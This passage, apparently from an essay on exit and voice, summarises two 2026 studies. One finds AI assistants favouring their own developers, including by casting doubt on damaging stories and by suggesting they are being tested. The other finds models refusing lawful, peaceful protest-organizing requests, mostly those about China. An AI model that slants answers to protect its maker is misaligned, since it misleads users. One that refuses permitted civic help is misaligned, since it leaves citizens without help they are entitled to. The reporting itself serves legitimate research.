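A survey experiment on publicly funded doctors' services in the United Kingdom looked at the first of these. Changing the number of alternatives had no effect on whether people would complain. When the provider responded to a complaint, people were more satisfied and less inclined to leave, especially if they were loyal. But people's survey answers may differ from what they would do, and having more alternatives doesn't necessarily make it easier to switch, since the other surgeries may all be full.

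Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) ran a laboratory experiment in which people could leave a joint project without knowing how committed their partner was. The experiment was about contributing and leaving, so it provides little evidence about complaining.

To test Clark and colleagues' model against Schoppa's, an experiment would need to offer exit, voice and loyalty as choices and include a manager who gains by ignoring people. Suppose a manager takes 10 tokens from each of six members and earns 15 for each one who stays. Complaining costs a member 3 tokens, and members can talk to one another first. The table shows what each model would predict as leaving gets harder.

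| What a member gets by leaving | Clark and colleagues | Schoppa |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers 6 of the 10 tokens | Members complain and the manager gives way | The manager usually gives way |
| Ends up 1 token worse off than by staying silent | Members stay silent | Few members complain and the manager rarely gives way |
| Cannot leave | Members stay silent | Members organize and the manager gives way most often |

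The result when members can't leave would be the most informative. If trapped members organized and won, the experimenters could find out why by telling half the managers exactly how much the members had lost. On Schoppa's account, complaints should achieve less with the managers who were told. Some managers would return tokens out of kindness, so the experiment would also need rounds in which nobody could complain.

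Managers should also say in advance how they would answer a complaint from each kind of member. Otherwise the experimenters would mostly see complaints from members who expected to succeed, and complaining would look more effective than it is. Even then, a laboratory game can't reproduce long-standing ties between neighbours or the fear of losing a job.

### Assistants that discuss their own developers

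In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI assistants play down their own developers' controversies. Someone who reads that an AI company has behaved badly might ask an assistant whether the story is true and whether to cancel her subscription. If that company made the assistant, the company's managers have a reason to prefer a mild answer. Finke and Casper published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the assistants' answers, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

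The researchers took 206 negative news stories about seven companies, mostly from the New York Times and links posted on the technology forum Hacker News. They asked three models from each company to discuss the stories, using 25 different questions. One question came from a subscriber wondering whether to boycott the company, and another from an employee wondering whether to resign. Others asked whether the story was accurate or whether regulators should respond.

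Other AI models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its tone, its content and whether it left out damaging information. Finke and Casper averaged the three scores, with higher numbers meaning a more favourable answer. A model might score highly on stories about its own developer because those stories were mild or because it was gentle with everyone, so the statistical analysis adjusted for each story's and each model's usual scores, as well as for the question and the judge. Finke and Casper use the term "partiality" for the extra favour that a company's models showed to that company after these adjustments. Partiality would be 1 if the models were as favourable as possible to their own company and as unfavourable as possible to the others.

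| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 points |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 points |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 points |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 points |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 points |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 points |
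| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 points |

Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their own developers. Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini and Gemma models did not. A company can evidently build a capable assistant without this bias, though the study doesn't show why only some models have it. Their developers may have intended it, or the training data may have included a lot of favourable writing by the developers' own staff. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the bias by itself to protect its own position.

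An average difference of 0.14 points would be impossible to notice in a single conversation, but some answers were much more lopsided. In one case, a customer had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 advised keeping the subscription. Finke and Casper chose that example because it was unusually favourable to the company. The advice could still have been sensible, since the scoring measured only how favourable an answer was to the company and not whether it was right.

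Anthropic's models sometimes played down a story by questioning whether it had happened. A keyword search suggested that 22 per cent of their answers about Anthropic raised the possibility of fabrication, compared with 9 per cent of their answers about other companies. Some of the events took place after the models' training data ended, but allowing for this barely changed the partiality estimates. Anthropic's models were also the only ones that sometimes warned users about who had made them. Opus 4.7, for example, declined to say whether to boycott Anthropic, citing "an obvious conflict of interest".

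For each of the four companies whose models were partial, the newest model tested was the least partial. This could mean that the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognizing a test. In at least 23 answers, Claude models suggested that the user might be testing them. The results for DeepSeek and Alibaba are less certain to hold for other news because they are based on few stories. Finke and Casper found no sign that the judges favoured their own developers, but their check wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the judges shared. The main results combine all 25 questions, so they don't show how slanted the advice about cancelling or resigning was.

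### Assistants asked to help with protest

An assistant can also refuse to help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models 216 political requests and 12 non-political ones. The person asking was always an ordinary citizen who wanted to do something lawful and peaceful. Half the political requests asked for help organizing other people, for example in a boycott, strike or petition. The other half asked for help with something the citizen would write without involving other people, such as an evidence-based brief.

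Liu and colleagues wrote each request in several versions. For example, one version asked for help with a boycott in Nanjing and Tianjin over the Chinese government's housing policy, another set the boycott in Berlin and Munich, and a third set it in two invented towns. They also varied whether the citizen supported or opposed the policy. Since the rest of the wording hardly changed, a difference in refusals between the Chinese and German versions must come from the place.

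Two AI reviewers decided whether each answer was a refusal. Sending the user to official channels without giving any help counted as a refusal, but giving partial help did not. Human coders checked 480 answers and agreed closely with the AI reviewers. The table shows the percentage of political requests in English that each group of models refused.

| Models | About China | About another country | About invented towns | Organizing others | Writing alone |
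|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Small open-weight: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 48.6 | 5.6 |

Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in Canada but refused when the request named Chinese cities. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, though the gap was much smaller. They might have refused because the user could be arrested, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

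The Chinese models refused requests to organize support for a government policy more often (54 per cent) than requests to write something against one (42 per cent). Earlier research similarly found that Chinese censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. The models, however, refused to write criticism more often than this research would suggest. They could usually tell criticism from organizing, since three of the four correctly labelled written criticism as involving no organizing about 95 per cent of the time.

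The organizing effect varied greatly between models. Doubao's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher for requests to organize than for requests to write, while DeepSeek's was slightly lower. All four models refused more requests about China than about other countries. Doubao also refused 61 per cent of the requests about other countries, so it seems to be cautious about politics in any country.

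It's less certain that the Chinese models object to political organizing in particular. They also refused to help organize harmless events, such as charity book drives, 8 percentage points more often than they refused to help write about them, and the difference was 27 points for political requests. One of the two tests Liu and colleagues applied couldn't rule out chance as the cause of the extra 19 points, because the comparison includes only four models.

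People in China would probably ask in Chinese. The organizing effect was about the same in Chinese, but the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries fell from 62 points to 18. The models more often gave heavily qualified help instead of refusing, and counting those answers as unhelpful raises the gap to 32 points. The smaller gap doesn't prove that Chinese speakers got more help, because the models might also have refused more requests about other countries.

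Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese law caused these patterns, since Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and methods. They regard their results as a snapshot of models that change quickly. Human coding of the full set of answers was still under way, and the Chinese-language results were preliminary.

### How an assistant could weaken voice

An assistant that refuses to help draft a petition makes complaining harder. In Clark and colleagues' game, a customer with an exit payoff (E) of 0.2 leaves without complaining if complaining would reduce her payoff by more than 0.8. Help with organizing matters more in Gehlbach's model, where even people who gain nothing by leaving can win concessions if organizing is easy enough.

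A slanted answer can stop people from leaving or complaining, because a customer who believes that a damaging story is false, or that every company does the same, has no grievance to act on. If the assistant refuses to answer, she at least knows to look elsewhere, but she may never notice a slant that Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to measure.

Users can easily get around the corporate slant by asking another company's assistant, and Finke and Casper recommend that journalists use more than one. A rival's assistant might be too harsh, though. The refusals about China are harder to avoid because all four Chinese models shared them, and people in China may not be able to use an American model. Downloading an open-weight model may not avoid them either, because it keeps any refusals its developer trained into it. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the refusals came from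 the models themselves and how many from filters in the companies' online services.

Neither study measured whether people complained, left or protested less as a result. People organized petitions before they had chatbots, and fear of the police deters protest in China much more than having to write a leaflet without a chatbot does. A slanted answer might have more effect on someone who is undecided about a subscription. Finke and Casper cite research by Fisher and colleagues suggesting that political bias in a model can influence its users, but a change in someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what she does.

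Researchers could test this on people with a real grievance, such as subscribers whom an AI company had charged twice. They would give everyone the same assistant, but secretly instruct it to treat the company leniently for half of the participants. A month later they would count how many people in each group had complained, cancelled or done nothing, and then tell all participants about the instruction. If the slant were as slight as in OpenAI's models, the trial would probably need thousands of participants to detect any effect.
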